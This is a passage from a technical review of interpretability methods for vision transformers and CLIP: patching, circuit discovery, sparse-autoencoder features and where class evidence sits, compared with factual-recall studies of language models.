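The zebra logit alone includes anything that raises the logits of all classes at once. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues remove this by subtracting the average logit of all classes. But the horse logit hardly affects an average over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so this measurement still includes most of what zebras and horses share.

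A patch can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the logit of another. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an extreme example from language models. If a patch removes a leading answer with a logit of 100, all the other answers become much more probable, although the patch added no evidence for any of them. Nanda suggests comparing the right answer with one that is wrong for both inputs. For a patch from a zebra photograph into a horse photograph, this could mean measuring the zebra logit minus the tiger logit.

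The divergence in the last row is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all classes:

divergence = sum over classes of p × log(p/q),

where p is a class's probability in the clean run and q its probability in the patched run. Each class counts in proportion to p. When the clean run gives the zebra 99%, the zebra dominates the sum, so even this measurement reveals little about the other classes.

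The choice of measurement can also change which site stands out. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL and calculated a ratio for how strongly the last token of the subject's name stood out. When they swapped the subject, the ratio was 4.33 by probability but only 1.22 by logit difference. When they used noise instead, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference.

CLIP doesn't have a fixed list of classes. Its image encoder turns a photograph into a vector, and the score for "zebra" is the similarity between this vector and the vector of a text about zebras. The text has no influence on the image encoder, so it doesn't act as a prompt for it. Replacing "zebra" with "striped animal" can change the score, but the photograph's vector stays the same.

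DINOv2 has neither classes nor text, so Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) had to construct a class score for it in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. In one version, they averaged the model's output vectors for many images of a class and measured how similar a new image's vector was to this average.

### Finding a circuit edge by edge

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, searched vision transformers for class circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that suffices for one behaviour, here recognising one class. Their method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), adapts a procedure from language models. For the class "zebra", it works like this:

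1. Collect 128 photographs that the network correctly classifies as "zebra", each with a copy in which an inpainting program has replaced the animal with background.
2. Draw the network as a graph. The attention heads and MLPs are nodes, and an edge connects each node to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream. Further edges lead from the input and to the class scores.
3. Run the network on both versions of each photograph and save what every component adds to the residual stream.
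4. Take one edge and give the receiving component the inpainted version of what the sending component contributes. Other components still receive the original version.
5. If this changes the zebra score by less than a set threshold, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it and keep it in the circuit.
6. Go through the remaining edges in the same way. Then measure how often the network still answers "zebra" when only the edges in the circuit are clean.

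An appendix has the rule in step 5 the other way round, which is presumably a slip.

Patching an edge (a single connection) is more specific than patching a site. A head might affect the zebra score through a later MLP, or directly, with the MLP only amplifying the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching edges can distinguish these two cases, which ordinary patching can't.

Żukowska and colleagues give all the heads in a layer one shared input to keep the search manageable. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads then has about 2,000 edges. On ViT-B, Vi-CD reached almost perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of these edges, or roughly 200.

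They call their criterion in step 5 the "target logit difference" but name no rival class, so it appears to be the change in the zebra logit itself. If so, an edge that supports all animals equally can stay in the zebra circuit. They prefer this criterion to the divergence over all classes because most vision classifiers, unlike language models, have no fixed vocabulary. That reason is good for CLIP but weak for a ViT-B with a fixed list of 1,000 classes.

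The size of a circuit also depends on the threshold. Żukowska and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class and network, aiming for the sparsest circuit that keeps more than 80% of the performance. The "under 10%" figure therefore applies to that standard, and a stricter one would probably require more edges.

### The gradient shortcut

Vi-CD has to patch every edge at least once, which is slow. Nanda's attribution patching estimates the effects of all possible patches together:

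estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × slope.

The slope is the rate at which the score changes with the activation in the corrupted run. One backward pass gives the slopes for all activations. Nanda estimated that this method would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Edge attribution patching applies the same approximation to edges.

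The estimate fails when the slope changes between the original and patched activations. Suppose the score is 0 until an activation a reaches 3, and a − 3 after that. A patch that raises a from 2 to 6 raises the score by 3, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is 0. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found the method accurate for attention heads but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP, where patches make larger changes.

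A variant that uses integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two values. In the example, the slopes at 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.75, and 0.75 × 4 gives the correct effect of 3.

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with edge attribution patching and a variant that uses integrated gradients. Edge attribution patching did little better on ViT-B than removing edges at random. The variant did better, but needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD for similar accuracy. Using 3, 5 or 10 integration points made little difference.

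The order of testing may explain part of this gap. When two edges carry the same information, a method that scores each edge separately in the intact network can miss both. Vi-CD keeps the first edge corrupted while it tests the second, so it finds the second.

Noisy gradients may also contribute. When Kim and colleagues corrected the gradients in their search for circuits in a vision transformer, the share of the class score that the circuits reproduced rose from 74.2% to 94.1%. A similar correction might help edge attribution patching, so the tenfold advantage over the standard methods may not hold against improved versions of them.

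Żukowska and colleagues used Prisma, an open-source toolkit, to adapt the gradient methods to vision transformers. Prisma provides a common interface for saving and changing activations in more than 75 vision and video transformers (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, *Prisma*, 2025). It also supports the circuit search that Vi-CD builds on, which came from work on language models.

### Different circuits for the same class

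Repeated searches for a class's circuit find similar circuits but not the same one each time, which suggests that a class does not have exactly one. Żukowska and colleagues ran 20 searches per class, each with a different sample of 128 photographs. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, two circuits of 200 edges would have about 165 in common.

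Some edges were much more reliable than others, and 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. The overlap increased steadily as the sample grew from 8 photographs to 128. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

Circuits for related classes also overlapped more than those for unrelated ones. The Pembroke corgi circuit was more similar to the Cardigan corgi circuit than to the revolver circuit, which most closely matched the circuits for the assault rifle and the rifle.

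Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation within a class mainly to redundancy, since several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. They also acknowledge that small differences early in a search can compound. Searching the same photographs several times with the edges in different orders would show how much of the variation comes from the procedure alone. Either way, an edge's absence from one circuit is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

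### Would a circuit that always answers "zebra" pass?

Żukowska and colleagues evaluate a zebra circuit on photographs of zebras. A network that classified every picture as a zebra would score 100% on this test.

A circuit needs some evidence of the animal to output "zebra", because with no edges the network would receive only activations from the inpainted photographs, where the animal is missing. But the circuit might pass on no more than "there is a large animal here", and the savannah in the background could supply the remaining evidence. It would then classify a horse on the same savannah as a zebra. Heimersheim and Nanda advise confirming a circuit on a wide range of inputs that vary everything it is supposed to respond to, and photographs of a single class don't provide that variation.

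In an appendix, Żukowska and colleagues partially check for this problem. Using ten classes that are easy to tell apart, including a fish, a church and a parachute, they merged the circuits of two classes and tested the result on photographs of both. They report that merged circuits could distinguish the classes without further training. This counts against the simplest version of the problem, in which a merged circuit gives the same answer for every image, because such a circuit would be right only half the time.

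But a merged circuit also contains the edges for the second class, so testing it doesn't measure how often the zebra circuit alone would classify a horse as a zebra. Horses would be a much harder test than churches. A direct test would run the zebra circuit on photographs of horses, take the corrupted activations from inpainted copies of those photographs, and count how often the output is "zebra".

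Żukowska and colleagues also searched for circuits on mixed sets of photographs, half from each of two classes. Most edges in these circuits had appeared in the circuits of both classes. They conclude that telling two classes apart reuses the pathways for recognising each one. The overlap could also mean that much of a class circuit is used for recognising objects in general. This overlap is probably inflated, because they counted an edge as belonging to a class if it had appeared in any of that class's runs.

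### Circuits that outperform the whole network

The same problem is more serious in Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, who mainly studied convolutional networks. They wanted circuits that don't change when someone adds or removes a few photographs. Their procedure has these steps:

1. Start with the photographs of one class and delete each with a probability of 0.6.
2. Run any circuit-finding method on the rest. Their standard choice ranks the channels (filters) in each layer by their relevance to the class and keeps the top ones.
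3. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
4. Keep a channel only if it is reliably present in more than 95% of the resulting circuits.

They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, the decision to keep a channel stays the same for any change to the set of photographs up to a certain size:

number of changes = log(1.5 − τ) / log(d), rounded down.

Here τ is the required share of circuits and d is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, the result is 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one photograph. Larger sets allow guarantees that cover up to 59 changes.

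Anani and colleagues argue that this removes channels for misleading cues. For example, the channels they dropped from the circuit for "digital watch" responded mostly to hands and wrists. But the guarantee covers only the circuit's stability, not what its channels represent. If nearly every photograph of a zebra includes grass, a channel for grass will appear in nearly every circuit and pass the test.

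To evaluate a circuit, they set all channels outside it to zero and measured accuracy on photographs of its class. For ResNet-101, a convolutional network, the best average results were:

| Photographs | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | **95%** |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | **94%** |

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong. The certified circuits used only about a third of the channels, yet they were right 13 times as often as the whole network.

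This comparison gives the circuits a large advantage. Anani and colleagues test each photograph with the circuit for its correct class, so the choice of circuit already reveals the answer, while the whole network has to choose among all the classes without that information. Removing channels that support rival classes could also make "crocodile" a more likely answer for any picture, even one without a crocodile. Anani and colleagues also observe that larger circuits include competing features and become less accurate, which fits this explanation.

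The comparison with ordinary circuits is fairer because they get the same hint. Even so, a circuit could score higher by predicting its class too readily. Testing it on photographs of other classes would reveal this.

### Suppressing a written label

Żukowska and colleagues also tested whether they could use a circuit to stop CLIP from naming a word written on a picture instead of the object. They wrote class names such as "espresso" across photographs, then ran Vi-CD with the written-on photographs as the clean inputs and the originals as the corrupted ones. The resulting circuit carries the influence of the written word.

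For each component that sends information along the circuit, they averaged the difference between its activations with and without text. This gave a direction v for each token. They then removed part of the activation h along it:

new h = h − α × max(0, c) × v, with c = (h · v)/(v · v).

The strength α is adjustable, and the maximum ensures that activations pointing away from the text direction stay as they are.

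| Text on the photograph | Answers matching the text | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → **2.8%** | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → **1.6%** | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → **3.1%** | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The drop in the first column is partly by design, because Żukowska and colleagues report results at the strength that reduced the attack's success by 90%. The loss of accuracy on photographs without text is more informative. Accuracy fell by just over one point when the intervention targeted text on the picture itself, but by about 7 points when it targeted text around the border.

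Repeating the procedure with the same number of random edges reduced accuracy about as much at high strengths, but suppressed the written word far less and not as consistently. Strong interventions on edges outside the circuit, up to the middle layers, even made the attack more successful. The circuit therefore carries more of the text's influence than edges in general do.

In a second test, which used class circuits for weapons, suppressing random edges came closer to matching the effect of suppressing the circuit. CLIP had to find the right caption for an image among captions that included words for weapons. Suppressing the assault rifle circuit in the image encoder reduced the rate of choosing a manipulated caption from 11.68% to 5.15%. Suppressing random edges reduced it to 9.09%, so about 40% of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right edges. The figures for the revolver and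 rifle circuits were similar.

### Removing attention heads from CLIP

A researcher can also start from a known error between two classes. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) had CLIP sort 25,416 photographs of people into 42 occupations. CLIP classified 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

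The encoder has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads. Because each head adds its output to the residual stream, Yasser and colleagues could compare that output with CLIP's text vectors for occupations and for words such as "woman". They looked for heads whose output aligned strongly with one demographic group. To test a head, they replaced its output with the head's average output over all photographs, which removes whatever depends on the particular photograph.

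They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predicted occupations are unrelated to gender and 1 if the relationship is as strong as possible. As a control, they drew random heads from the same layers ten times.

| | Bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, all heads intact | 0.381 | 64.30% |
| Gender, four selected heads averaged | **0.362** | 64.72% |
| Gender, four random heads averaged | 0.381 ± 0.002 | 64.16% ± 0.27 |
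| Age, all heads intact | 0.224 | 64.30% |
| Age, three selected heads averaged | 0.222 | 64.50% |
| Age, three random heads averaged | 0.226 ± 0.001 | 63.87% ± 0.45 |

Matching the layers is important because late heads influence the output more directly than early ones. But Yasser and colleagues also tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds for selecting heads and kept the one that reduced bias most on the same photographs without lowering accuracy. They did no such search for the random heads, so the control isn't matched in that respect. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result for gender, since the reduction is nine or ten times the spread among the random draws, but a test on new photographs would estimate the size of the reduction more reliably.

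A single head in the last layer was responsible for most of the change among doctors. Averaging it raised the share of female doctors whom CLIP classified correctly from 13.4% to 26.3%, and averaging all four heads raised it to 29.6%. The share for male doctors hardly changed.

At the same time, accuracy on photographs of nurses fell by 5.4 points. A researcher who measured only the doctor class would have seen only an improvement. Yasser and colleagues present the experiment as a way to diagnose bias and warn that it doesn't produce a neutral classifier.

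The age heads had almost no overall effect. Among guards, where the difference between age groups was largest, averaging these heads slightly increased the bias. Information about age may be spread over many heads, or the comparison with text vectors may be poor at finding it.

### Graffiti and freight cars

A head usually does several things at once, so averaging it removes more than the property under study. Kim and colleagues used smaller units called features, which they found by training sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder expresses an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and many respond to something recognisable, such as green surfaces or round fruit.

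In GPT-2 small, autoencoders typically use 12 to 74 features per token, but Joseph and colleagues found that they use more than 500 per image token in CLIP. A circuit with only a few features per layer therefore leaves out much of what is active.

Kim and colleagues built a circuit by working backwards from a class score. They chose the most important features in the last layer, then those in the layer before with the strongest estimated effect on them, and so on. They tested the circuits on 1,500 photographs with a supervised vision transformer:

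| | Random features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Class score that the circuit reproduces alone | 30.2% | **94.1%** |
| Class score lost on removing the circuit | 78.1% | 99.6% |

These are averages over circuits of different sizes. The sufficiency test clearly separates the selected features from random ones, but the necessity test is much less informative because removing random features also eliminated most of the class score.

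The "freight car" circuit for one photograph included features for wheels, containers and graffiti. Graffiti is common on freight cars but doesn't make something a freight car. Kim and colleagues removed such misleading features for seven classes. They then used photographs collected in earlier work that show the misleading object without the class itself, such as graffiti without a freight car.

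They used the area under the curve to measure how well the class score separates these photographs from real examples of the class. This is the probability that, for example, a real freight car gets a higher "freight car" score than a picture with graffiti alone. Removing the features raised the average area from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all the training images of a class reached 0.917.

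This test includes pictures that aren't of freight cars, so a classifier that always answered "freight car" would do badly on it. The test is therefore more convincing evidence about a class than accuracy on freight cars alone.

### A causal test for abstract concepts

Ding and colleagues studied classes with no fixed appearance, such as "angry". They propose that CLIP recognises this concept through concrete features, such as the red face and flames that an icon for "angry" might show. They approximated each MLP with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. Then they traced paths of features back from the score for "angry" and labelled the features with words for what the icons show.

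They did run a causal test, adding random noise to the features on the paths with the largest estimated contributions to the class score. With noise at three times the base level on features that carried half of the total contribution, the probability of the right concept fell to about a seventh. At the highest noise level, the loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) rose by between 1.45 and 3.40, depending on how many paths they disturbed. The same noise on an equal number of features outside the circuit raised the loss by at most 0.0058.

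The control matches the number of features and the level of noise, but not how active the features are. Each layer's transcoder has 49,152 features and uses only 1,024 at any one token, so many of the random features may have little to do with the icon. Random features with similar activity would be a stricter comparison.

In a second test, Ding and colleagues kept the circuit and disturbed everything else. The circuit alone did no better than a random one of the same size. They then restored other features in order of activation. The class score recovered to 50% of its normal value with 3% of these features restored, and to 98% with 4%. Three control conditions stayed between 22% and 24%. When they disturbed the real circuit, restoring all the other features didn't bring the score back.

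The circuit is therefore necessary but not sufficient in these tests. Ding and colleagues call the missing part small, but 4% of a layer's features is almost 2,000, more than the transcoder uses at any one token. The circuit may need a large share of the features active on the icon.

The causal test also doesn't test the step from fire to anger on its own. Ding and colleagues chose features by their contribution to the score, so the noise affected colours, shapes, objects and anything else on the strongest paths. To test their explanation directly, they could disturb only the features labelled "fire" and check whether the score for "angry" falls more than the scores for other concepts, especially those whose icons also contain flames.

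## Why is a located site harder to interpret in vision than in a language model?

A class score depends on every step from pixels to label, such as detecting flames and then inferring "angry" from them. Patching can show that a site affects the score without showing which step happens there. With a language model, researchers can narrow this down by asking it a different question about the same subject.

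### What a change of question reveals

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave two GPT models prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models correctly continued with "Apple". They then stopped the last token from attending to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, for several adjacent layers at a time. Blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, and blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%. The two effects peaked at different depths, with information about the relation reaching the last token before information about the subject.

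Geva and colleagues also examined the words most strongly associated with the vector at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words were related to the subject. They conclude that early MLPs collect many properties of the subject and that attention later extracts the one that the relation specifies. They observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

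*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) holds the relation constant across many prompts and finds attention heads that respond to it almost regardless of the subject. The relation words account for more than ten times as much of these heads' effect on the output as the subject does. Patching the top heads of this kind didn't reduce performance on average, which suggests they don't depend on the subject.

Researchers can also test whether a site holds one property or everything about the subject. *RAVEL* (2024) requires an intervention to change one property of an entity and leave the others unchanged. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of making a model say that Paris is in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. Checking this takes at least two prompts, one about the country and one about the language.

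Even in a language model, a located site may hold much more than the property in the prompt, but a second prompt can reveal this. *MIB* (2025) found that swapping a city's whole vector in Gemma-2 2B failed to separate its country from its continent and language. Distributed alignment search, which swaps only a learned part of the vector, separated them better in the middle layers.

### One question for every photograph

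A vision-language model can receive the same picture with two different prompts. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses pictures that conflict with general knowledge, such as a blue strawberry. One prompt directs the model to what the picture shows, and the other to what is normally true. Patching between the two runs locates components that influence whether the answer comes from the picture or from general knowledge.

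An image classifier takes no text prompt, so two runs on the same photograph are identical and patching between them changes nothing. Researchers have to change the photograph, which changes the visual input along with any stored information about its content that the network might use.

Suppose that restoring a site brings back the "zebra" prediction. The site could have any of several roles. Further patches from other pictures would help to distinguish them:

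| Possible role of the site | A test |
|---|---|
| Detecting stripes | Patch from a striped sofa. The zebra score should rise. |
| Combining parts into an animal | Patch from a zebra cut into shuffled pieces. The score should rise much less than with an intact zebra. |
| Identifying the category | Patch from a very different picture of a zebra. The score should rise, but a striped sofa should have little effect. |
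| Passing the signal on | Restore what the site receives but keep its own contribution corrupted. The score should still rise. |

An ordinary restoration score can't distinguish these roles. If the roles form a single chain, in which each step depends only on the one before, restoring any step gives a score of 1. The tests in the table aren't conclusive either, because a sofa differs from a zebra in more than its category, and a site can have several roles.

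The word "recall" is also less clear for a classifier. The prompt about the Space Needle doesn't mention Seattle, so the language model must have learned the connection in training. A classifier that labels a photograph "zebra" also relies on training, but it only identifies what the photograph shows. That is closer to working out that "Space" and "Needle" together name a tower than to stating where the tower is. Recall in the stricter sense would mean supplying something the photograph doesn't show, such as that zebras live in Africa, and a standard classifier has no output for that.

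Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, offer some evidence that classifiers nonetheless use a kind of memory. They describe an MLP as a list of pairs, each with a key and a value:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … ,

where m₁ measures how well a token matches the first key and v₁ is the vector that the MLP adds in response. In the later layers, they found values that closely resembled the vectors by which the classification head recognises particular classes. Correctly classified images also activated the values for their own class more often than misclassified ones did.

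These values look like stored categories, but Vilas and colleagues left open what the keys respond to. A key that leads to "zebra" might match stripes alone, in which case the MLP links a texture to a class. Or it might match a nearly complete description of a zebra, in which case the MLP only labels an animal that earlier layers have already recognised.

### Can CLIP or a second task supply the question?

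CLIP seems to offer a remedy, because a researcher can compare the same photograph with "a zebra", "stripes" or "grass". S and colleagues write its score as a product:

score = image vector · text vector.

If a patch changes the image vector by Δ, it changes each text's score by the dot product of Δ and that text's vector, ignoring any rescaling of the vectors to a standard length. Suppose Δ is (0.3, 0.1) and the text vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for "a zebra", (1, 0) for "stripes" and (0, 1) for "grass". The three scores rise by 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10, and the researcher needs only one patched run to calculate all three changes.

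Comparing a site's effects on different scores is still useful. A site that raises the score for "stripes" but not for "an animal" is probably not a general animal detector. But the request for a texture never reaches the image encoder, so no site there can correspond to that request the way a relation head in a language model corresponds to a request for a city.

Even in many vision-language models, the question doesn't affect the image tokens. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) studies models in which each token attends only to earlier ones. The image comes before the question, so its tokens are the same whatever the question is. As expected, patching them between two runs with different questions recovered almost nothing.

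Another option is to put two classification heads on one backbone, the shared body of the network. One head could classify the animal and the other its surroundings. A patch that changes "zebra" to "horse" but doesn't change "savannah" would pass a version of RAVEL's test. But as with CLIP, the backbone does the same computation for both heads, so patching can't find a site that selects which of the two questions to answer.

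Fine-tuning a separate network for each question changes the computation. But if a site matters in a counting network and not in a colour-naming network, the difference could come from the question or from other effects of training.

*Finding Visual Task Vectors* (Hojel, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied a closer equivalent to a relation, using a model that takes its instructions as pictures. The model, MAE-VQGAN, receives a two-by-two grid with an example input, an example output, a new image and an empty square to fill in. If the example shows a grey photograph and its coloured version, the model should colour the new image. If it shows a photograph and a mask of the main object, the model should produce a mask. A researcher can therefore keep the new image fixed and change only the task.

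Hojel and colleagues averaged each attention head's output over many examples of one task. They then removed the example from the grid and patched some of these averages, chosen by a search, into a run on a new image. With the right averages patched in, the model performed the task better without an example than it normally does with one. Some of its activations therefore represent the task separately from the particular image.

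Earlier work on language models had looked for such task vectors at the last token of the prompt. An image has no obvious equivalent of that token, so the search also involved choosing among the CLS token, the 49 tokens of the new image and the 49 tokens of the empty square.

The comparison with a relation is imperfect. The four tasks were separating an object from its background, brightening, filling in a missing region and colouring, which all transform a picture rather than retrieve different facts about one object. The averages could also carry typical colours of a task's outputs along with the instruction. Hojel and colleagues mention this risk for a simpler score that they used to rank activations.

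### Evidence moves away from the object

A researcher with a suitable question would still have to decide which image tokens to patch. Information about the zebra spreads beyond the tokens that cover it, so patching only those tokens, the natural choice, may miss some of it.

Vilas and colleagues applied the classification head, which normally reads only the CLS token, to every image token after the last layer of ViT-B/32. The correct class ranked first out of 1,000 for 71.91% of object tokens and 56.24% of background tokens. When they blocked attention between image tokens, the share for all image tokens fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. An image token evidently needs information from other tokens before the correct class can be read from it.

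With all the object's tokens removed from the input, 38.68% of the background tokens still gave the correct class. Background tokens therefore don't get all their class information from the object. Some of it presumably comes from typical surroundings, such as grass around a zebra. The shape of the gap may also help, because the remaining tokens keep their position embeddings and so reveal the outline of what is missing.

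Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, tested which parts of the picture the classifier needs. They ranked the patches by how similar each image token was to the CLS token in the network's output, then masked some of the patches in the original picture and ran the classifier again.

| Masked image patches | Effect on accuracy of ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|
| Most similar to the CLS token, up to 70% of the picture | No loss, and in some cases a gain of 1.2% |
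| Least similar to the CLS token, 70% of the picture | A drop of up to 60% |

The most similar tokens lay mostly in the background. Shi and colleagues argue that the network takes a shortcut by using background tokens to represent the whole image. The masking results support only part of this. If the classifier depended on the background's appearance, masking the background should lower accuracy. It seems more likely that the evidence comes from the object and that attention then copies it into background tokens. Patching one of these tokens could have a large effect even though masking the pixels at its position has none.

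When Shi and colleagues limited attention to small neighbourhoods in every layer of a smaller transformer, the most similar token lay within the object's box in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Long-range attention therefore appears both to help classification and to spread information.

Where the class seems to be also depends on how one reads the tokens. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) compared the average score for the correct class over the object with its average over the background, using the same score as Vilas and colleagues. The object scored higher in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16, but in only 2.0% for a CLIP model and 1.4% for DeiT-S, an ordinary classifier. Almost all the classifiers they tested were more than 88% accurate, so DeiT-S's reversed pattern isn't a sign of failure.

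The apparent conflict between the ViT-B/16 result and Shi and colleagues' finding that similarity was highest in the background may come from differences in method. Shi and colleagues compared tokens with the CLS token and looked for a single peak, while Schaffer and colleagues compared average class scores. For networks that classify through the CLS token, Schaffer and colleagues used the layer before the last. Shi and colleagues used the last layer, where training such a network does not constrain the image tokens.

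Schaffer and colleagues also proved that the pattern can be arbitrary. In a small transformer, different weights can produce exactly the same logits while the object scores higher than the background, lower than it or about the same. In a simplified version, the object's token holds a zebra score s, and attention multiplies s by a before adding it to the CLS token. The CLS token receives 3 whether s = 3 and a = 1 or s = −3 and a = −1. A map of s would show strong evidence for a zebra in the first network and strong evidence against it in the second. Patching avoids this problem because setting s to 0 takes 3 away from the CLS token in both networks.

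Researchers also disagree about what some background tokens contain. In many vision transformers, a few image tokens have unusually long vectors. According to Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, earlier researchers thought these tokens lose their local content and store information about the whole image instead. Those researchers added register tokens, which have no image patch of their own, to hold this information.

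*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) concludes instead that the long vectors mostly carry background texture while register tokens carry higher-level content. The evidence is captions that a vision-language model wrote for the image patches that most activate each feature. But a caption of a patch of grass will mention grass even if the token for that patch also stores "zebra", so this is weak evidence against the earlier view.

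The amount of class information in a single token also varies with training. *SiamJEPA* (2026) used a linear probe to predict ImageNet classes from one random image token per picture, and compared several encoders. The probe's accuracy was 54.2% with one encoder, 30.0% with another and 1.8% with a third. With the third encoder, accuracy rose to 68.2% when the probe used the average of all the tokens.

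If a network uses this information, patching one token at a time may show little effect, either because other tokens make up for a corrupted one or because restoring a single token isn't enough.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced the spread with patching itself. They used pictures of birds and cars in which a cue, such as the background, influences the prediction. For each picture they made a version without the cue. They then ran the original and, at one layer at a time, replaced the tokens where the cue had been with those from the cue-free run. The share of the cue's effect that this removes is

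(original − patched) / (original − cue-free),

where each term is the logit of the originally predicted class. In ViT-B/16, the difference between the two runs usually spread beyond the cue's own tokens while the swap still worked. Later the swap stopped working, at a median depth of 57% of the network for birds and 62% for cars, or around layer 7 of 12. The cue still influenced the prediction, but replacing its original tokens no longer removed that influence.

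A sweep that patches only the zebra's tokens could therefore find no effect in a network's later layers even though the network still relies on the zebra. Wang and Lu's test doesn't show whether other image tokens carry the influence by then or the CLS token has already absorbed it. Swapping the CLS token together with the cue's tokens would help distinguish these cases.

Patching a larger region makes the location less precise. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, patching all image tokens almost fully restored answers about where objects were. Patching only the tokens in the objects' rows and columns restored less, and patching only those inside the objects' bounding boxes restored the least. Rows and columns generally cover more tokens than boxes, so patching them may have restored more partly because the patch was larger.

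### What the architecture guarantees

Some patching results are certain before anyone runs the experiment. If the classification head reads only the CLS token, and the clean and corrupted runs give different outputs, then the restoration scores at the two ends of the network must be:

| Restored tokens | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| All image tokens | 1 | 0 |
| CLS token | 0 | 1 |

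Before the first layer, the image tokens contain the entire picture, and the CLS token is the same for every picture. After the last layer, the image tokens no longer affect the output. Every sweep will therefore show importance moving from the image tokens to the CLS token, and only the route and depth of this transfer can be informative.

Attention in the last layer can still move information from the image tokens to the CLS token, but the MLP after it processes each token separately, so whatever it adds to an image token can't affect the prediction.

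This may explain a result from Vilas and colleagues, who measured how often the class that an MLP favoured became the class that the token favoured. In most networks, this peaked around the second-to-last layer, the last one in which an MLP can influence the prediction through image tokens. In a network that averages its image tokens instead of reading a CLS token, the peak was in the last layer. A peak near the end of a classifier may therefore depend on both where the network recognises objects and where the head reads its input.

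In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained simpler replacements for the MLPs of a 12-layer CLIP model. They substituted these for the MLPs at some tokens and layers and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The original model scored 61.65%.

| Layers with substitute MLPs | Image tokens only | CLS token only |
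|---|---|---|
| Last two | 61.25% | 61.39% |
| Last five | 61.69% | 61.86% |
| All twelve | **51.12%** | 61.74% |

In the last layer, the MLP hardly matters for image tokens by design. In the other late layers, accuracy may have held up because the substitutes imitate the original MLPs well, so the result doesn't show that those MLPs are unimportant for image tokens. The drop when all twelve layers are replaced is also hard to attribute to the early MLPs alone, since small errors there can grow through the network.

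### How much of this is peculiar to vision?

The architecture guarantees some patching results in language models too. Restoring all the subject's tokens before the first layer always gives a full recovery, and so does restoring the last token of the prompt after the last layer. Zhang and Nanda showed that results on language models also depend on the type of corruption and the output measure.

A text prompt also doesn't ensure that a model recalls a fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) examined 1,209 prompts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset. For 510, the model may have relied on a shortcut, such as a template that suggests the answer on its own or a person's name that hints at a nationality. Only about 478 were likely cases of exact recall. Geva and colleagues also used 1,209 CounterFact prompts for GPT-2, presumably the same ones, so their account of recall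 may rest partly on prompts where the model guessed. An image's background can suggest the answer in a similar way, as a savannah suggests a zebra, and researchers can check for both shortcuts by removing the subject.

Images are easier to work with in some respects. A researcher can outline an object exactly and keep every pixel outside it unchanged. A classifier also gives a score to every possible answer on a complete list. A language model can express the same answer in several ways and may split it into several tokens. Geva and colleagues tracked only the first token, which could be "Wash" for "Washington".

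Language models also spread out evidence, as *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues in its title, but to a lesser degree than vision models. A name usually has a few tokens, while an object in a photograph can cover dozens. In a GPT-style model, a subject also can't affect the tokens before it, whereas an object in a photograph can affect every token in the picture. This second difference comes from the type of attention, not from vision. It fits the more diffuse early site that Park and Jo found in diffusion language models, which also attend in both directions.

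The lack of a common landmark, such as the last token of a name in text, is a problem more specific to images, and even an exact outline of the object doesn't supply one.

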